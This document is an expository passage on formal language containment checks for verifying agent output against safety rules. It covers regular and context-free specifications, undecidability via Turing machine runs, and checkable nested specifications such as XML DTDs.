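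The check can take much more computation if the automaton is nondeterministic, which is common because regular expressions translate most directly into such automata. Swapping accepting and non-accepting states no longer gives the complement, since the same string can have one run that ends in an accepting state and another that does not. The standard remedy is to build a deterministic automaton whose states are sets of the old states, but *n* states have 2ⁿ subsets, and sometimes nearly all of them are needed. For example, a nondeterministic automaton needs 11 states for the rule "the tenth symbol from the end is `ask`", while a deterministic one needs 1,024 because it must record which of the last ten symbols were `ask`.

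Kasai and Iwata proved that checking whether a context-free language is contained in a regular one is EXPTIME-complete when the specification is a nondeterministic automaton. An algorithm can solve this problem in exponential time, and the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with such an algorithm. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so no algorithm solves every case of this one in polynomial time. Their 1992 paper uses the term "regular set" and explains separately that a nondeterministic automaton describes it. The abstract of the journal version, *Some EXPTIME Complete Problems on Context-Free Languages* (1993), names the automaton explicitly, which makes it harder to mistake the theorem for one about all regular specifications.

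Kasai and Iwata's proof encodes a game in which two players take turns moving pebbles between nodes. A rule (a, b, c) lets a player move a pebble from a to c if b also holds a pebble and c is empty. A player wins by reaching a target node or by leaving the opponent without a move. Deciding whether the first player can force a win was already known to be EXPTIME-complete. Kasai and Iwata write a grammar whose strings describe candidate strategies. Each string includes an answer to every possible reply, and a matching symbol later undoes each move. For each of the *n* nodes, a two-state automaton tracks whether a pebble is there and rejects strings that misdescribe the position. A string that all *n* automata accept describes a winning strategy.

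The specification in this proof is "at least one of the *n* automata rejects". A small nondeterministic automaton can check it by branching at the start into one run per automaton. Containment then fails exactly when the first player can force a win. Kasai and Iwata also prove that the problem remains EXPTIME-complete even when the model's language is recognized by a deterministic pushdown automaton.

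The hard specifications in this proof are built with "or", while safety policies are mostly lists of rules joined by "and". That is fortunate, because

L ⊆ S₁ ∩ S₂ if and only if L ⊆ S₁ and L ⊆ S₂.

A policy of 20 rules with three states each therefore takes 20 small checks. Combining the rules first could produce an automaton with 3²⁰ states, about 3.5 billion. The check L ⊆ S₁ ∪ S₂ cannot be split this way, because some strings of L may be only in S₁ and others only in S₂.

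Another way to avoid the exponential step is to describe the forbidden strings directly. An automaton for "anything, then a banned pattern, then anything" describes the counterexamples, so it can go into the product without being complemented. Determinism matters only for taking the complement, so this automaton can be nondeterministic. Kasai and Iwata show that the product construction works on nondeterministic automata in polynomial time, because it only has to find one accepting run.

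Some automata have empty moves, which change the state without reading a symbol. Pasti and colleagues show that the original construction ignores runs that use them. In one example, the grammar generates only `ab` and the automaton accepts `ab` using an empty move between the two letters, yet the product grammar generates nothing. A verification check passes when the product grammar generates nothing, so this error would hide a violation. Their extended construction handles empty moves and keeps the grammar's asymptotic size the same.

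### Testing a few strings instead

Researchers working on nondeterministic specifications have looked for ways to limit the exponential work to the instances that require it. Ganty, Ranzato and Valero (2019), in *Complete Abstractions for Checking Language Inclusion*, reduce the check to a finite number of membership tests. Their algorithm applies the grammar's rules in rounds, collecting the strings they produce until it has enough to decide the check, and then tests whether each string is in the specification. Any string that is not in the specification is a counterexample.

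The question is how to tell when the collection is large enough to settle an infinite language. The answer uses a quasiorder, a relation ≤ between strings in which every string is related to itself and u ≤ v and v ≤ w together imply u ≤ w. The relation should mean that v is at least as acceptable as u, wherever the two occur. Once u is in the collection, v is then redundant. Doveri and colleagues list the conditions that make this sound:

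- If u is in the specification and u ≤ v, then v is in the specification.
- If u ≤ v, the relation still holds after adding the same symbol to the same end of both strings.
- Every infinite sequence of strings contains some string u and a later string v with u ≤ v.
- An algorithm can decide whether u ≤ v.

The algorithm stops because the infinite-sequence condition prevents it from endlessly finding strings that no earlier string covers. The condition on adding symbols keeps covered strings covered when the grammar builds longer strings from them.

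We can define a suitable quasiorder from the automaton by letting u ≤ v if, whenever u can take the automaton from state p to state q, v can too. Doveri and colleagues use this order to check that all strings of `a`s followed by equally many `b`s belong to `a*b*`. After four rounds, the collection for the start variable contains only ε and `ab`. The fifth round adds `aabb`, which can take the automaton between the same pairs of states as `ab`, so the algorithm stops. Testing whether ε and `ab` belong to `a*b*` is enough to decide the question for the whole infinite language.

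In an example by Ganty and colleagues, however, the check finds a string that the specification does not allow. The grammar generates all strings with exactly one *b* and any number of *a*s before and after it. The specification allows strings that begin either with *b* or with an *a* followed by any number of *b*s and another *a*. The algorithm stops with the collection `b`, `ab` and `ba`, and `ab` is the counterexample.

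On the file agent, the order lets the algorithm discard even more strings. We can drop the failed state from the ask rule's automaton, so that `delete` has no move from state 0, because the method never takes a complement. With the original grammar, the algorithm only needs to test ε and `read`, since every other string has the same pairs as `read`. With the extra rule `S → ask S delete`, the string `ask read delete` has no pairs, so it is ≤ every other string. The algorithm then only needs to test this string, and the test fails.

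The Myhill order, which is broader, would also reduce the original check to one test. It sets u ≤ v if replacing u with v in an allowed string always gives another allowed string. Under the ask rule, `read` ≤ ε, because deleting a `read` from an allowed string never breaks the rule. The string `read` therefore covers everything in L(G), and testing it alone proves containment. Doveri and colleagues show that no order meeting the four conditions relates more strings than this one. However, each comparison in the Myhill order is itself a containment problem between regular languages. That problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, whereas comparing sets of state pairs takes only polynomial time.

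An implementation can drop the strings and keep only their sets of pairs, discarding any set that contains another. This is called an antichain algorithm. If the automaton is deterministic and has a move for every symbol, the sets are Minamide's state maps, and none contains a different one, so this step only removes duplicates. It is more useful when the automaton is nondeterministic or has missing moves.

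The worst case remains exponential. Deciding whether a context-free language is contained in a regular one is EXPTIME-complete, as Doveri and colleagues state in their overview. An earlier paper by Ganty and colleagues describes containment for "regular and context-free languages" as PSPACE-complete, but that result is for two regular languages given by nondeterministic automata.

The check takes polynomial time even with a nondeterministic specification if the grammar is straight-line, meaning that each variable generates at most one string. Such a grammar is in effect a compressed text. *On the Use of Quasiorders in Formal Language Theory* (Valero Mejía, 2020) uses the method to search such texts for regular expressions without decompressing them. Counting the matching lines takes time linear in the compressed size, and the resulting tool was up to 40% faster than highly optimised programs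 that decompress and search. In verification, the method suits checking a single very long output, such as a compressed log of an agent's actions.

### Which safety rules are regular

All of these methods require a regular specification, one that a fixed number of states can check. Many practical rules qualify:

| Rule | Kind | What the state records | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| `delete` never comes directly after `open` | Banned pattern | Whether the last symbol was `open`; failure | 3 |
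| No `delete` before the first `ask` | Ordering | Whether `ask` has occurred; failure | 3 |
| At most five `delete`s | Bounded count | The number so far, 0 to 5; failure | 7 |
| At most three files open at once, and no `close` without an open file | Bounded nesting | The number open, 0 to 3; failure | 5 |

The rule "authenticate before accessing data", from the customer-service tests by Kamath and colleagues, is an ordering rule of the same form.

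Rules about arguments are regular if the possible values form a fixed, finite list. Suppose an agent manages 30 named files and may delete a file only if it has asked about that file earlier. A single automaton would have to record which files the agent has asked about, which takes 2³⁰ states plus one for failure. But the rule is a conjunction of 30 rules, one per file, and each needs only three states, so splitting it as described above makes the check easy.

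If file names can be strings of any length, the same rule is no longer regular, because no fixed number of states can store an arbitrary name for later comparison. It is not context-free either, because a stack returns a name's symbols in reverse order, which does not help to compare the name with a second copy.

The rule "At no point have there been more `delete`s than `ask`s" is not regular either, because it requires a counter with no upper limit, as the nesting rule N does. Both rules are context-free. Capping the count would make either one regular but would change the rule: an agent that opens one file more than the cap and closes them all correctly would fail. Some specifications with unlimited nesting have their own decision procedures.

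## Why no general check exists for context-free specifications

A rule that requires an unlimited counter, such as the nesting rule N, needs a context-free specification. No algorithm can decide containment for all such specifications, even when the language on the model side is very simple. The proof uses the halting problem, the undecidable problem of determining whether a given program ever halts, and translates each instance of it into a grammar. An algorithm that could check every grammar would therefore solve the halting problem.

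### Turing machines and halting

A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer. It has a finite set of states, a tape of cells that each hold one symbol, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. For each state and each symbol under the head, a rule gives the symbol to write, whether to move one cell left or right, and the next state. The machine stops when it enters a halting state. Because the tape is unlimited, it can carry out any computation that an ordinary program can.

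No algorithm decides, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write a program D that takes a program's text and runs H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

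### Writing a run as a string

A configuration is a snapshot of a machine during a computation. We write it as a string by putting the state directly before the symbol under the head. The string `0q11` describes a tape containing 011, with the machine in state q and its head on the first 1.

Consider a toy machine that starts in state p on a tape containing 111 and halts in state h. Only two of its rules come into play:

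- In state p on a 1, write 0, move right and enter state q.
- In state q on a 1, write 1, move left and enter state h.

The machine halts after two steps, and its configurations are `p111`, `0q11` and `h011`. To record the whole run as one string, put the mark # around the configurations and write every second one backwards:

`#p111#11q0#h011#`

The reversal suits a stack, which pops symbols in the reverse of the order they were pushed. If a pushdown automaton pushes `p111` one symbol at a time, the last tape cell ends up on top. The next configuration is written backwards, so it also begins with its last cell. The automaton can therefore pop one symbol for each symbol it reads and compare the two configurations cell by cell.

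Most cells must be identical, because one step changes a configuration only near the head. A move to the right turns `pX` into `Yq`, where X is the symbol the machine reads and Y the one it writes. A move to the left turns `ZpX` into `qZY`, where Z is the cell to the left of the head. If the head runs past the end of the written tape, the next configuration also gains a blank cell there. There are finitely many such changes, so the automaton can store the machine's rules in its own states. *Undecidable problems about context-free languages*, a set of University of Chicago course notes, describes the comparison as a check that every group of three neighbouring symbols either stays the same or changes as a rule allows.

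### A grammar for every string that contains an error

A string fails to be a valid halting run if it contains even one error. *Computation History of a Turing machine* sorts the errors into four kinds:

- The string is not a sequence of configurations between # marks, for instance because one of them contains two states.
- It does not begin with the machine's starting configuration.
- It does not end in a halting configuration.
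- Some configuration does not follow from the one before it.

A finite automaton can detect a malformed string, a wrong start or a wrong end. To detect an illegal step, a pushdown automaton guesses where the step begins and skips everything before it. It pushes one configuration onto its stack, compares it with the next, and accepts if they show a discrepancy. Because the automaton is nondeterministic, it accepts a string if at least one guess leads to a discrepancy, and it rejects a valid run because no guess does.

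The string `#p111#01q0#h010#` has one such error. It starts correctly and halts correctly, and the step from `0q10` to `h010` follows the rule for state q. But the step before that changes the last cell from 1 to 0 while the head is at the other end of the tape. When the automaton guesses that the first step is faulty, it pushes `p111` and then compares as follows:

| Popped from the stack | Read in the valid string | Read in the faulty string |
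|---|---|---|
| `1`, the last cell | `1`, copied correctly | `0`, a change |
| `1` | `1`, copied correctly | `1`, copied correctly |
| `1`, then `p` | `q`, then `0`, as the rule for p requires | `q`, then `0`, as the rule for p requires |

The symbol beneath the first popped `1` is another `1`, not a state, so the head was not on the last cell and no rule could have changed that cell. The automaton accepts the faulty string.

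An automaton with one stack can find an illegal step in a machine's run, but it cannot in general confirm that every step is legal. To compare the first two configurations, it empties the stack while reading the second, so it has nothing left to compare with the third. The proof relies on the fact that the strings with an error form a context-free language, even though the machine's valid runs may not.

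*Undecidable Problems About Context-Free Languages* (Das, 2021) describes an automaton that finds an illegal step without any configuration being written backwards. The automaton picks a position in one configuration and uses its stack only as a counter, pushing one symbol for each cell between that position and the preceding # mark. It then pops those symbols to reach the same position in the next configuration and compares three symbols there.

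Context-free languages are closed under union, so a single grammar, E, can generate every string with at least one of the four kinds of error. Das points out that an algorithm can write out E from the machine's rules and input without running the machine. Avoiding the run is essential because it might never end.

If the machine never halts, it has no valid halting run. Every string then contains an error, and L(E) = Σ*. If the machine halts, exactly one string is missing from L(E), namely the record of the run. For the toy machine, E generates every string over its alphabet except `#p111#11q0#h011#`. Hence

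L(E) = Σ* if and only if the machine does not halt.

An algorithm for universality would answer the question on the left for every E, and so would solve the halting problem. Universality is therefore undecidable for context-free grammars.

### From universality to containment

The condition L(E) = Σ* is equivalent to Σ* ⊆ L(E), where the model's output language, Σ*, is regular because a single-state automaton recognises it. So no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary regular output language lies within an arbitrary context-free specification. Σ* also arises naturally in practice, because a softmax model under plain sampling can produce every string.

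Context-free grammars can generate Σ* too, so containment and equivalence between two grammars are also undecidable.

| Model side | Specification side | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Regular | Decidable |
| Context-free | Regular | Decidable |
| Regular | Context-free | Undecidable |
| Context-free | Context-free | Undecidable |

Containment can be undecidable even when one side is regular, as in the third row. Someone who assumed that one regular side was enough might put great effort into approximating a network by a finite automaton, wrongly expecting to be able to check the automaton against any grammar.

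The product construction does not help here, because it requires the complement of the specification. The complement of L(E) is the set of valid halting runs, and deciding whether that set is empty means solving the halting problem.

If the grammar describes the forbidden strings instead of the allowed ones, no complement is needed, and an algorithm can check any regular output language against it. No algorithm can do this for every context-free output language. For any machine, Hoogeboom constructs two grammars, one that checks the steps from even-numbered configurations and one that checks those from odd-numbered configurations. A single stack is enough for each check because it is empty again after every pair of configurations. The strings that both grammars generate are exactly the machine's valid runs, so an algorithm that decided whether two arbitrary grammars have a string in common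 would also decide whether an arbitrary machine has a valid run, which is impossible.

### Fixing one of the two sides

These results concern algorithms that accept any pair of languages. A developer may need less, such as checking one agent against many specifications, or many agents against one specification. *On the equivalence and containment problems for context-free languages* (Hopcroft, 1969) studies the case where one grammar is fixed.

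The answer for a fixed model side depends on whether its language is bounded. A language L is bounded if some fixed strings w₁, …, w_k satisfy

L ⊆ w₁* w₂* … w_k*,

so that every string in L consists of some number of copies of w₁, then some number of copies of w₂, and so on. The language `open* read* close*` is bounded, but `(read | ask delete)*` is not, because its two pieces can alternate in any pattern. The difference shows in how many strings there are of each length. The bounded language has 66 strings of length 10 and 231 of length 20, while the unbounded one has 89 and 10,946. According to *Unboundedness problems for machines with reversal-bounded counters* (2023), the number of strings in a context-free language grows polynomially with length if the language is bounded and exponentially otherwise.

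The same paper gives Hopcroft's theorem in full. For a fixed context-free language L₀, an algorithm can decide whether L₀ ⊆ L(K) for any given grammar K if and only if L₀ is bounded. Boundedness helps because the numbers of copies of w₁ to w_k determine a string. For a context-free language, a formula of Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, can describe which combinations of these numbers occur. Presburger arithmetic is decidable, so an algorithm can check whether every combination that occurs in L₀ also occurs in L(K).

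The file agent's output language L(G) is unbounded, since the agent can perform `read` and `ask delete` in any order. The undecidability of its case has a short direct proof:

1. Take any grammar over the symbols 0 and 1, and replace each 0 by `read` and each 1 by `ask delete`.
2. Add to its language every string that does not consist only of those two pieces. The added strings form a regular language, so the result is still a context-free specification.
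3. L(G) lies within this specification exactly if the original grammar generates every string of 0s and 1s.

Universality remains undecidable over two symbols, because fixed-length blocks of 0s and 1s can encode the symbols of a larger alphabet. So no algorithm can check even this small agent against every context-free specification. The same is true of any agent that can repeat two unrelated actions in any order, and that includes most useful agents.

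Given strings w₁ to w_k, it is easy to test whether every string a grammar generates belongs to the regular language w₁* … w_k*. *Detecting and Explaining (In-)equivalence of Context-Free Grammars* (2024) describes this test, which is decidable because it checks whether a context-free language is contained in a regular one. An algorithm can also decide in polynomial time whether such strings w₁ to w_k exist for a given grammar.

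When the specification is fixed, whether a complete check exists depends on the specification. If it is regular, an algorithm can check every context-free model against it. Some specifications that are not regular, including N, also have a complete check, but others have none. One example uses a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine from a description on its tape. The specification contains every string except this machine's valid halting runs. Suppose the model's outputs are all the strings that begin with the starting configuration for one particular description. This language is regular, and it lies within the specification if and only if the described machine never halts.

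Hopcroft proved that no algorithm can determine which fixed context-free specifications have a complete check. Even when one is guaranteed to exist, there is no general procedure for finding it. Each new specification may therefore need its own mathematical argument.

Whether a context-free grammar generates exactly a fixed regular language is decidable if and only if that language is bounded. If it is bounded, an algorithm can decide both whether the grammar generates only strings in the language and whether it generates all of them. The ask rule R is unbounded, since `open` and `read` can occur in any order. An algorithm can still decide whether a grammar generates only strings that R allows, but no algorithm can decide for every grammar whether it generates all of them. The boundedness criterion does not extend to fixed languages that are not regular, because Hopcroft found unbounded ones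 for which equivalence is decidable.

### Recognising a regular language behind a grammar

Some context-free grammars generate regular languages. For example, `A → ε | read A | A read` generates `read*`. If a program could detect such grammars and replace each with an equivalent finite automaton, the product construction could handle them.

No program can do this for every grammar. The reason is a theorem by Greibach (1968), in *A Note on Undecidable Properties of Formal Languages*, which covers a wide range of properties. In the version that Hoogeboom gives, a property of context-free languages is undecidable if it meets three conditions:

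- Every regular language has the property.
- At least one context-free language lacks it.
- If a language has the property, it still has it after one keeps only the strings with a particular ending and deletes that ending.

Being regular meets all three. To see how the proof works, take the nesting rule N as the language that lacks the property. Let K be any grammar over the same alphabet Σ, let # be a new symbol, and form the language

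N#Σ* ∪ Σ*#L(K).

If K generates every string, the combined language is Σ*#Σ*, which is regular. Suppose instead that K fails to generate some string w, and consider only the strings that end in #w, with that ending deleted. The right-hand part of the union contributes nothing, because w is not in L(K), and the left-hand part leaves exactly N. Since N is not regular, the combined language cannot be regular. A test for regularity would therefore decide whether K generates every string.

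The same argument works for any other property that meets the conditions. Greibach lists several consequences, including that it is undecidable whether a context-free language is deterministic, meaning that a pushdown automaton with at most one possible move at each point can recognise it. Deciding whether a language belongs to an easier class is thus often impossible, just as checking containment directly is. A developer can avoid this problem by writing the specification in a restricted form from the start.

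Knowing that a grammar generates a regular language is not enough to construct an equivalent finite automaton. The language of the grammar E is always regular, since it is either Σ* or Σ* with one string removed. But no algorithm can construct the right automaton for every E, because checking that automaton for universality is easy and would show whether the machine halts. Hoogeboom uses a similar example to make this point.

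Encoded runs can also be used to prove limits on what a program can learn from examples. In *Language Generation*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) consider a learner that knows two infinite languages and sees strings from one of them, without knowing which. After enough examples, it must produce only new strings from the correct language. Examples that belong to both languages don't help the learner identify the correct one, so the number it needs depends on how many strings the two share. Arenas and colleagues build two pushdown automata that each check alternate steps of a run, and they allow two versions of every # mark. A halting run with *t* configurations then gives 2^t shared strings, so no algorithm can calculate, from two pushdown automata, a number of examples that is sure to be enough.

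### Finding violations and confirming their absence

When both languages have grammars, a search through all strings in order of length eventually finds any violation, but it never ends if the containment is true. For a regular specification, we can calculate in advance how far to search, because the product grammar has a known size and, if it generates anything, it generates some string below a length that depends on that size. For context-free specifications, no computable function of the sizes of the two grammars can limit the length of the shortest violation. If one did, a program could decide containment by testing every string up to that limit, but containment is undecidable. A developer who has tested all strings of up to 1,000 symbols has proved containment only for those strings.

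Mathematical proof can confirm many containments that a search for violations cannot. But if a proof system proves only true containments and a program can check its proofs, some true containments must remain unproved, however the proofs are found. Otherwise, a program could decide containment by searching for a proof and a violation at the same time, since one of the searches would always succeed. This is impossible because containment is undecidable.

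### Grammars that people actually write

A natural objection is that a theorem about all grammars may have little bearing on the specifications developers write. Those specifications, for nested files or well-formed data, have a simple structure, and nobody writes one to describe the failed runs of a Turing machine.

The objection is right that many particular cases are easy. A short argument about the rules of G showed that L(G) ⊆ N, and software can also find such arguments. The tool in *Detecting and Explaining (In-)equivalence of Context-Free Grammars* compared grammars that students wrote in exercises and proved most, but not all, of the equivalences. Undecidability does not rule out a tool that answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" and is correct whenever it answers "yes" or "no".

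However, difficult grammars need not look anything like a machine. Hopcroft and Ullman (1969), in *Formal Languages and Their Relation to Automata*, derive the same undecidability results from Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle about pairs of strings. The player chooses a sequence of pairs, with repetition allowed, and wins if the upper strings joined together equal the lower strings joined together. One of their examples has these pairs:

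| Pair | Upper string | Lower string |
|---|---|---|
| `a` | 1 | 111 |
| `b` | 10111 | 10 |
| `c` | 10 | 0 |

The sequence `b a a c` is a solution, since both rows read 101111110. Another of Hopcroft and Ullman's puzzles has the pairs 10/101, 011/11 and 101/011, and has no solution because the lower row always stays one symbol ahead. They can show this by following the few possible choices, but no algorithm can decide for every such puzzle whether a solution exists.

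Each puzzle translates into a containment question. For the example in the table, let the model's grammar be

`T → 1 T a | 10111 T b | 10 T c | 1 a | 10111 b | 10 c`

The model's grammar generates the upper row for any sequence of pairs, followed by the names of the pairs in reverse. A second grammar does the same for the lower row, and the specification forbids exactly the strings that this second grammar generates. A deterministic pushdown automaton can recognise the forbidden strings by popping the right lower string for each name. Such automata can be complemented, so the specification is also context-free. The containment holds if and only if the puzzle has no solution. Here it fails, with `101111110caab` as a counterexample. The model's grammar has six short rules, and one can't tell from looking at them that the general problem is undecidable.

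Some instances are also as hard as well-known problems in mathematics. A program can search for positive whole numbers that satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n greater than 2, and halt if it finds any. The grammar E for this program generates every string, but proving this amounts to proving Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. A general algorithm for universality would have settled the question when run on E.

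Real systems have finite memory and usually a limit on output length, so strictly speaking their output languages are finite and every check on them is decidable. But the check can still take exponential time. In *On the equivalence, containment, and covering problems*, Hunt, Rosenkrantz and Szymanski (1976) encoded machine runs that are exponentially long in the size of the grammar to prove that testing whether two grammars are equivalent takes exponential time, even if both generate finite languages. Containment between such grammars also takes exponential time in the worst case, because two containment checks settle equivalence.

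## Nested specifications that can still be checked

An algorithm can check any context-free grammar against the nesting rule N, even though no algorithm can do this for every context-free specification. Grammars can also be checked against a family of richer specifications, including the schemas that describe XML documents. In all of these specifications, a symbol's effect on the height of the specification's stack does not depend on what the stack contains. An algorithm can therefore calculate how much unfinished nesting any part of a valid output can have, and a part that exceeds this limit proves a violation.

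### Checking that every string is balanced

To get a string's reduced form, we cancel each opening symbol against its matching closing symbol, which leaves the unmatched closings followed by the unmatched openings. For the nesting rule we also drop `read`, `ask` and `delete`, so `close read open open close` has the reduced form `close open`. A string is balanced exactly when its reduced form is ε. With several kinds of bracket, a string such as `(]` has no reduced form, and no balanced string contains it.

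The reduced form of two joined strings depends only on the reduced forms of the parts. A checker can therefore compute a set of reduced forms for each variable of a grammar, much as Minamide's procedure for regular specifications computes sets of state maps. But unlike state maps, there are infinitely many possible reduced forms, so something else must guarantee that the computation terminates.

Minamide and Tozawa, in *XML Validation for Context-Free Grammars* (2006), improve a method by Jean Berstel and Luc Boasson that supplies one. One of their examples, written here with ordinary brackets and with start variable `I`, is

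`I → ( ( X ) )` and `X → ) ) ( ( | ( X )`

The forms for `X` come out as follows:

1. The string `))((` has nothing to cancel, so it is its own reduced form.
2. Wrapping it in a pair of brackets gives `())(()`, which reduces to `)(`.
3. Wrapping `)(` gives `()()`, which reduces to ε.
4. Wrapping ε gives `()`, which also reduces to ε, so nothing new can appear.

The set for `X` is `))((`, `)(` and ε. The rule for `I` puts two opening brackets before each of these and two closing brackets after it, and all three results reduce to ε. So every string the grammar generates is balanced, even though `X` generates some unbalanced strings.

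The same rule for `I` determines when the checker can stop. It puts two openings before `X` and two closings after it, so a string from `X` can have at most two unmatched closings and two unmatched openings. A form that exceeds either limit proves a violation. For example, if a developer adds the rule `X → X (`, the checker finds the form `))(((`, which has three unmatched openings, and the counterexample is `((` followed by `))(((` and `))`. For any other grammar, the checker finds strings *u* and *v* such that the start variable can derive *u*`X`*v*, and sets the limits by counting the unmatched symbols in each. Only finitely many forms fit within these limits, so the calculation always ends.

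For the file agent's grammar G, every rule gives ε, which confirms that L(G) ⊆ N. An agent that rotates its log file is a better test:

`S → open Q close` and `Q → read | close open | Q Q`

The forms for `Q` are ε and `close open`, and joining two copies of `close open` gives `close open`. Both forms reduce to ε between the outer `open` and `close`, so this agent passes too. Suppose the developer forgets half of the rotation and adds `Q → open`. The form `open` is within the limit for `Q`, but it gives `S` the form `open`, so the check fails on `open open close`.

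The limit can be exponentially large, because a small grammar can double a string many times. With two kinds of bracket, the number of forms up to that length can be doubly exponential. Minamide and Tozawa avoid most of this work by observing that, in a balanced grammar, two forms of the same variable can differ only by closings and their matching openings inserted in the middle, as `)(` and `))((` do. The forms `(` and `[` do not differ in this way, so the algorithm can stop as soon as it finds both for one variable. This reduces the time to exponential.

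Minamide and Tozawa conjectured that polynomial time would be enough, and proved it in *Complexity Results on Balanced Context-Free Languages* (2007). Bertoni, Choffrut and Radicioni later published another proof, but *Monoid-based Approach to the Inclusion Problem on Superdeterministic Pushdown Automata* (Uezato and Minamide, 2016) points out an error in it. The proof assumes that two forms must be equal if joining each to the same string gives the same result. But `)(` and `))((` are different, and `)))(((` followed by either one reduces to `)))(((`.

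An algorithm can also check in polynomial time whether every string a grammar generates is a prefix of some balanced string. For the file agent, this specification is Pref(N), which lets files remain open. With one kind of bracket, counting is enough. The prefixes of a context-free language form another context-free language, and a violation is a prefix with more `close` than `open` symbols. A formula of Presburger arithmetic can describe which pairs of counts occur, so an algorithm can tell whether any such prefix exists. The rule that there are never more `delete`s than `ask`s has the same form, with `ask` as the opening symbol, and can be checked the same way.

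### Rules about what each block contains

Balance alone allows anything between an `open` and its `close`. A stricter specification might require every such block to contain at least one `read` that is not inside a nested block. Document type definitions (DTDs) are a standard notation for rules of this kind in XML, a text format built from nested pairs of tags. Minamide and Tozawa model DTDs as XML-grammars, which have exactly one rule per tag. Each rule gives a regular expression for the sequence of elements directly inside that tag.

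Such a rule is local: it relates a block to its immediate contents and to nothing else. The checker can therefore consider each tag separately. It collects all the sequences that can occur directly inside that tag, which Berstel and Boasson call the tag's surface, and compares them with the regular expression. In the string

`<a><b></b><c></c></a><a><d></d></a>`

the surface of `a` contains the sequences `b c` and `d`. A surface may need counting. In one of Minamide and Tozawa's examples, a tag can contain any number of `a` elements followed by equally many `b` elements. But every surface of a context-free language is context-free, so the product construction can compare it with a regular expression. Together with a check on the outermost element, these comparisons decide containment.

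The file agent's grammar G fails the rule about reads. Its production `S → open S close` allows the inner `S` to be empty, so the surface of a block includes the empty sequence, and `open close` is a counterexample.

Extracting the surfaces takes more work when a tag opens in one variable and closes in another. Minamide and Tozawa take a grammar from Donald Knuth that generates *n* empty `b` elements, then `<a>`, then *n* empty `c` elements, then `</a>`. One variable generates everything except the final `</a>`. They split it into a part before `<a>` and a part after it, which makes every variable balanced but loses the link between the two counts, so the new grammar also allows unequal numbers of `b`s and `c`s. This doesn't affect the check against a DTD, because both grammars allow any number of `c`s inside `a`, and a DTD cannot compare that number with the number of `b`s outside. The whole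 procedure takes exponential time.

Some rules depend on more than the tag, such as "no `delete` inside a block that is itself inside another block". An XML-grammar has only one rule for all blocks, so it cannot treat inner blocks differently. A regular hedge grammar can, because it allows several variables for the same tag, here one for outer blocks and one for inner blocks. A hedge is a sequence of trees, which is what a balanced string describes. Regular hedge grammars correspond to more expressive XML schema languages such as RELAX NG.

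The check for hedge grammars assigns each balanced string one of finitely many values, which records everything about the string that matters to the specification. Suppose the tags are `a` and `b` and the specification requires exactly one `b` element. The values none, one and many are then enough. Joining two strings adds their values. Wrapping a string in `a` leaves its value unchanged, while wrapping it in `b` turns none into one and anything else into many.

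For a string that is not balanced, the checker keeps the unmatched tags and replaces each balanced stretch before, between and after them with its value. The string `</a><b></b><a>` becomes the sequence "none", `</a>`, "one", `<a>`, "none". If the grammar has passed the balancedness check, each variable has finitely many reduced forms and there are finitely many ways to fill the gaps, so the calculation stops.

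This algorithm takes doubly exponential time, which is unavoidable in the worst case because the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete. Tozawa and Minamide proved the lower bound even for parenthesis grammars, a simple type in which each rule produces either a plain symbol or a sequence of variables inside one pair of brackets. The problem is hard because the model's grammar need not build a string in the order of its nesting, so an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket can come from parts of the derivation that are exponentially far apart.

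### Checking the web pages of four PHP programs

Minamide and Tozawa tried both methods on four publicly available PHP programs. The analyser behind Minamide's verified procedures supplied a grammar for each program's output. The specification was the DTD for XHTML 1.0 Transitional, a version of HTML that follows XML rules. They checked the nesting and order of tags on each program's top page and ignored text, comments and attributes.

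| Program | Grammar rules | Deepest nesting | Hedge method | XML-grammar method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebCalendar | 170 | 8 | 0.0121 s | 0.0492 s |
| marktree | 54 | Unlimited | 0.0023 s | 0.0127 s |
| phpScheduleIt | 42 | 15 | 0.0062 s | 0.0191 s |
| mrtask | 70 | 11 | 0.0059 s | 0.0281 s |

The times do not include producing the grammars. The hedge method was faster on all four programs despite its worse theoretical bound, possibly because its implementation was simpler. Both were fast because real pages have simple structure. No variable left more than eight tags unmatched, and the set of values for the strict version of XHTML had only 58 members.

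Programs that defeat both methods are easy to write. One starts with `<div>` in one variable and `</div>` in another, and may add an empty paragraph after the `<div>`. It then doubles both variables *n* times and prints them. The XML-grammar method took 1.0, 6.5 and 34.5 seconds for *n* = 10, 11 and 12. The hedge method could not handle *n* above 5, because in the grammar each copy of `<div>` may or may not have a paragraph after it, and the method tracks every combination.

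All of these programs were ordinary software, not learned systems. The analyser could derive a grammar because the steps that assemble the output are written in the PHP source code. Even so, Minamide and Tozawa had to repair several validity bugs and rewrite parts of the programs to make the analysis precise enough. The timings suggest that the containment check is fast enough to be practical once someone has a grammar of this size, such as one that filters a model's output.

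### Superdeterministic automata

Sheila Greibach and Emily Friedman had already found a larger class of checkable specifications in 1980. A superdeterministic pushdown automaton is a deterministic pushdown automaton that meets three further conditions:

- It accepts a string only if its stack is empty at the end.
- There is a limit on how many moves it can make in a row without reading a symbol.
- When it reads a given symbol in a given state, the next state and the change in stack height are always the same, whatever the stack contains.

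The contents of the stack can still affect which symbols the automaton pushes and whether it gets stuck. An automaton for N meets the conditions with a single working state. It adds one marker when it reads `open`, removes one when it reads `close`, and leaves the stack unchanged for the other symbols.

In *Alternate Stacking Technique Revisited* (2008), Nguyen and Ogawa give the language of *a*s followed by equally many *b*s as an example of a superdeterministic language, and the language of *a*s followed by at least as many *b*s as one that is not. An automaton for the second language would push a symbol for each *a*, and could be in the same state after five *a*s or after ten. Ten *b*s would then have to empty the stack in both cases, removing five symbols in one and ten in the other, which breaks the condition on height.

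The model's side of the check can be any context-free grammar. Uezato and Minamide prove this by extending the argument about unmatched brackets. Suppose the start variable can derive w₁`X`w₂, and let w be a string derived from `X`. The automaton can push only a limited number of symbols while reading w₁, so if it must remove more than that while reading w, it gets stuck. It can also remove only a limited number while reading w₂, so if reading w leaves more than that behind, the stack is not empty at the end. In both cases w₁ww₂ is a counterexample.

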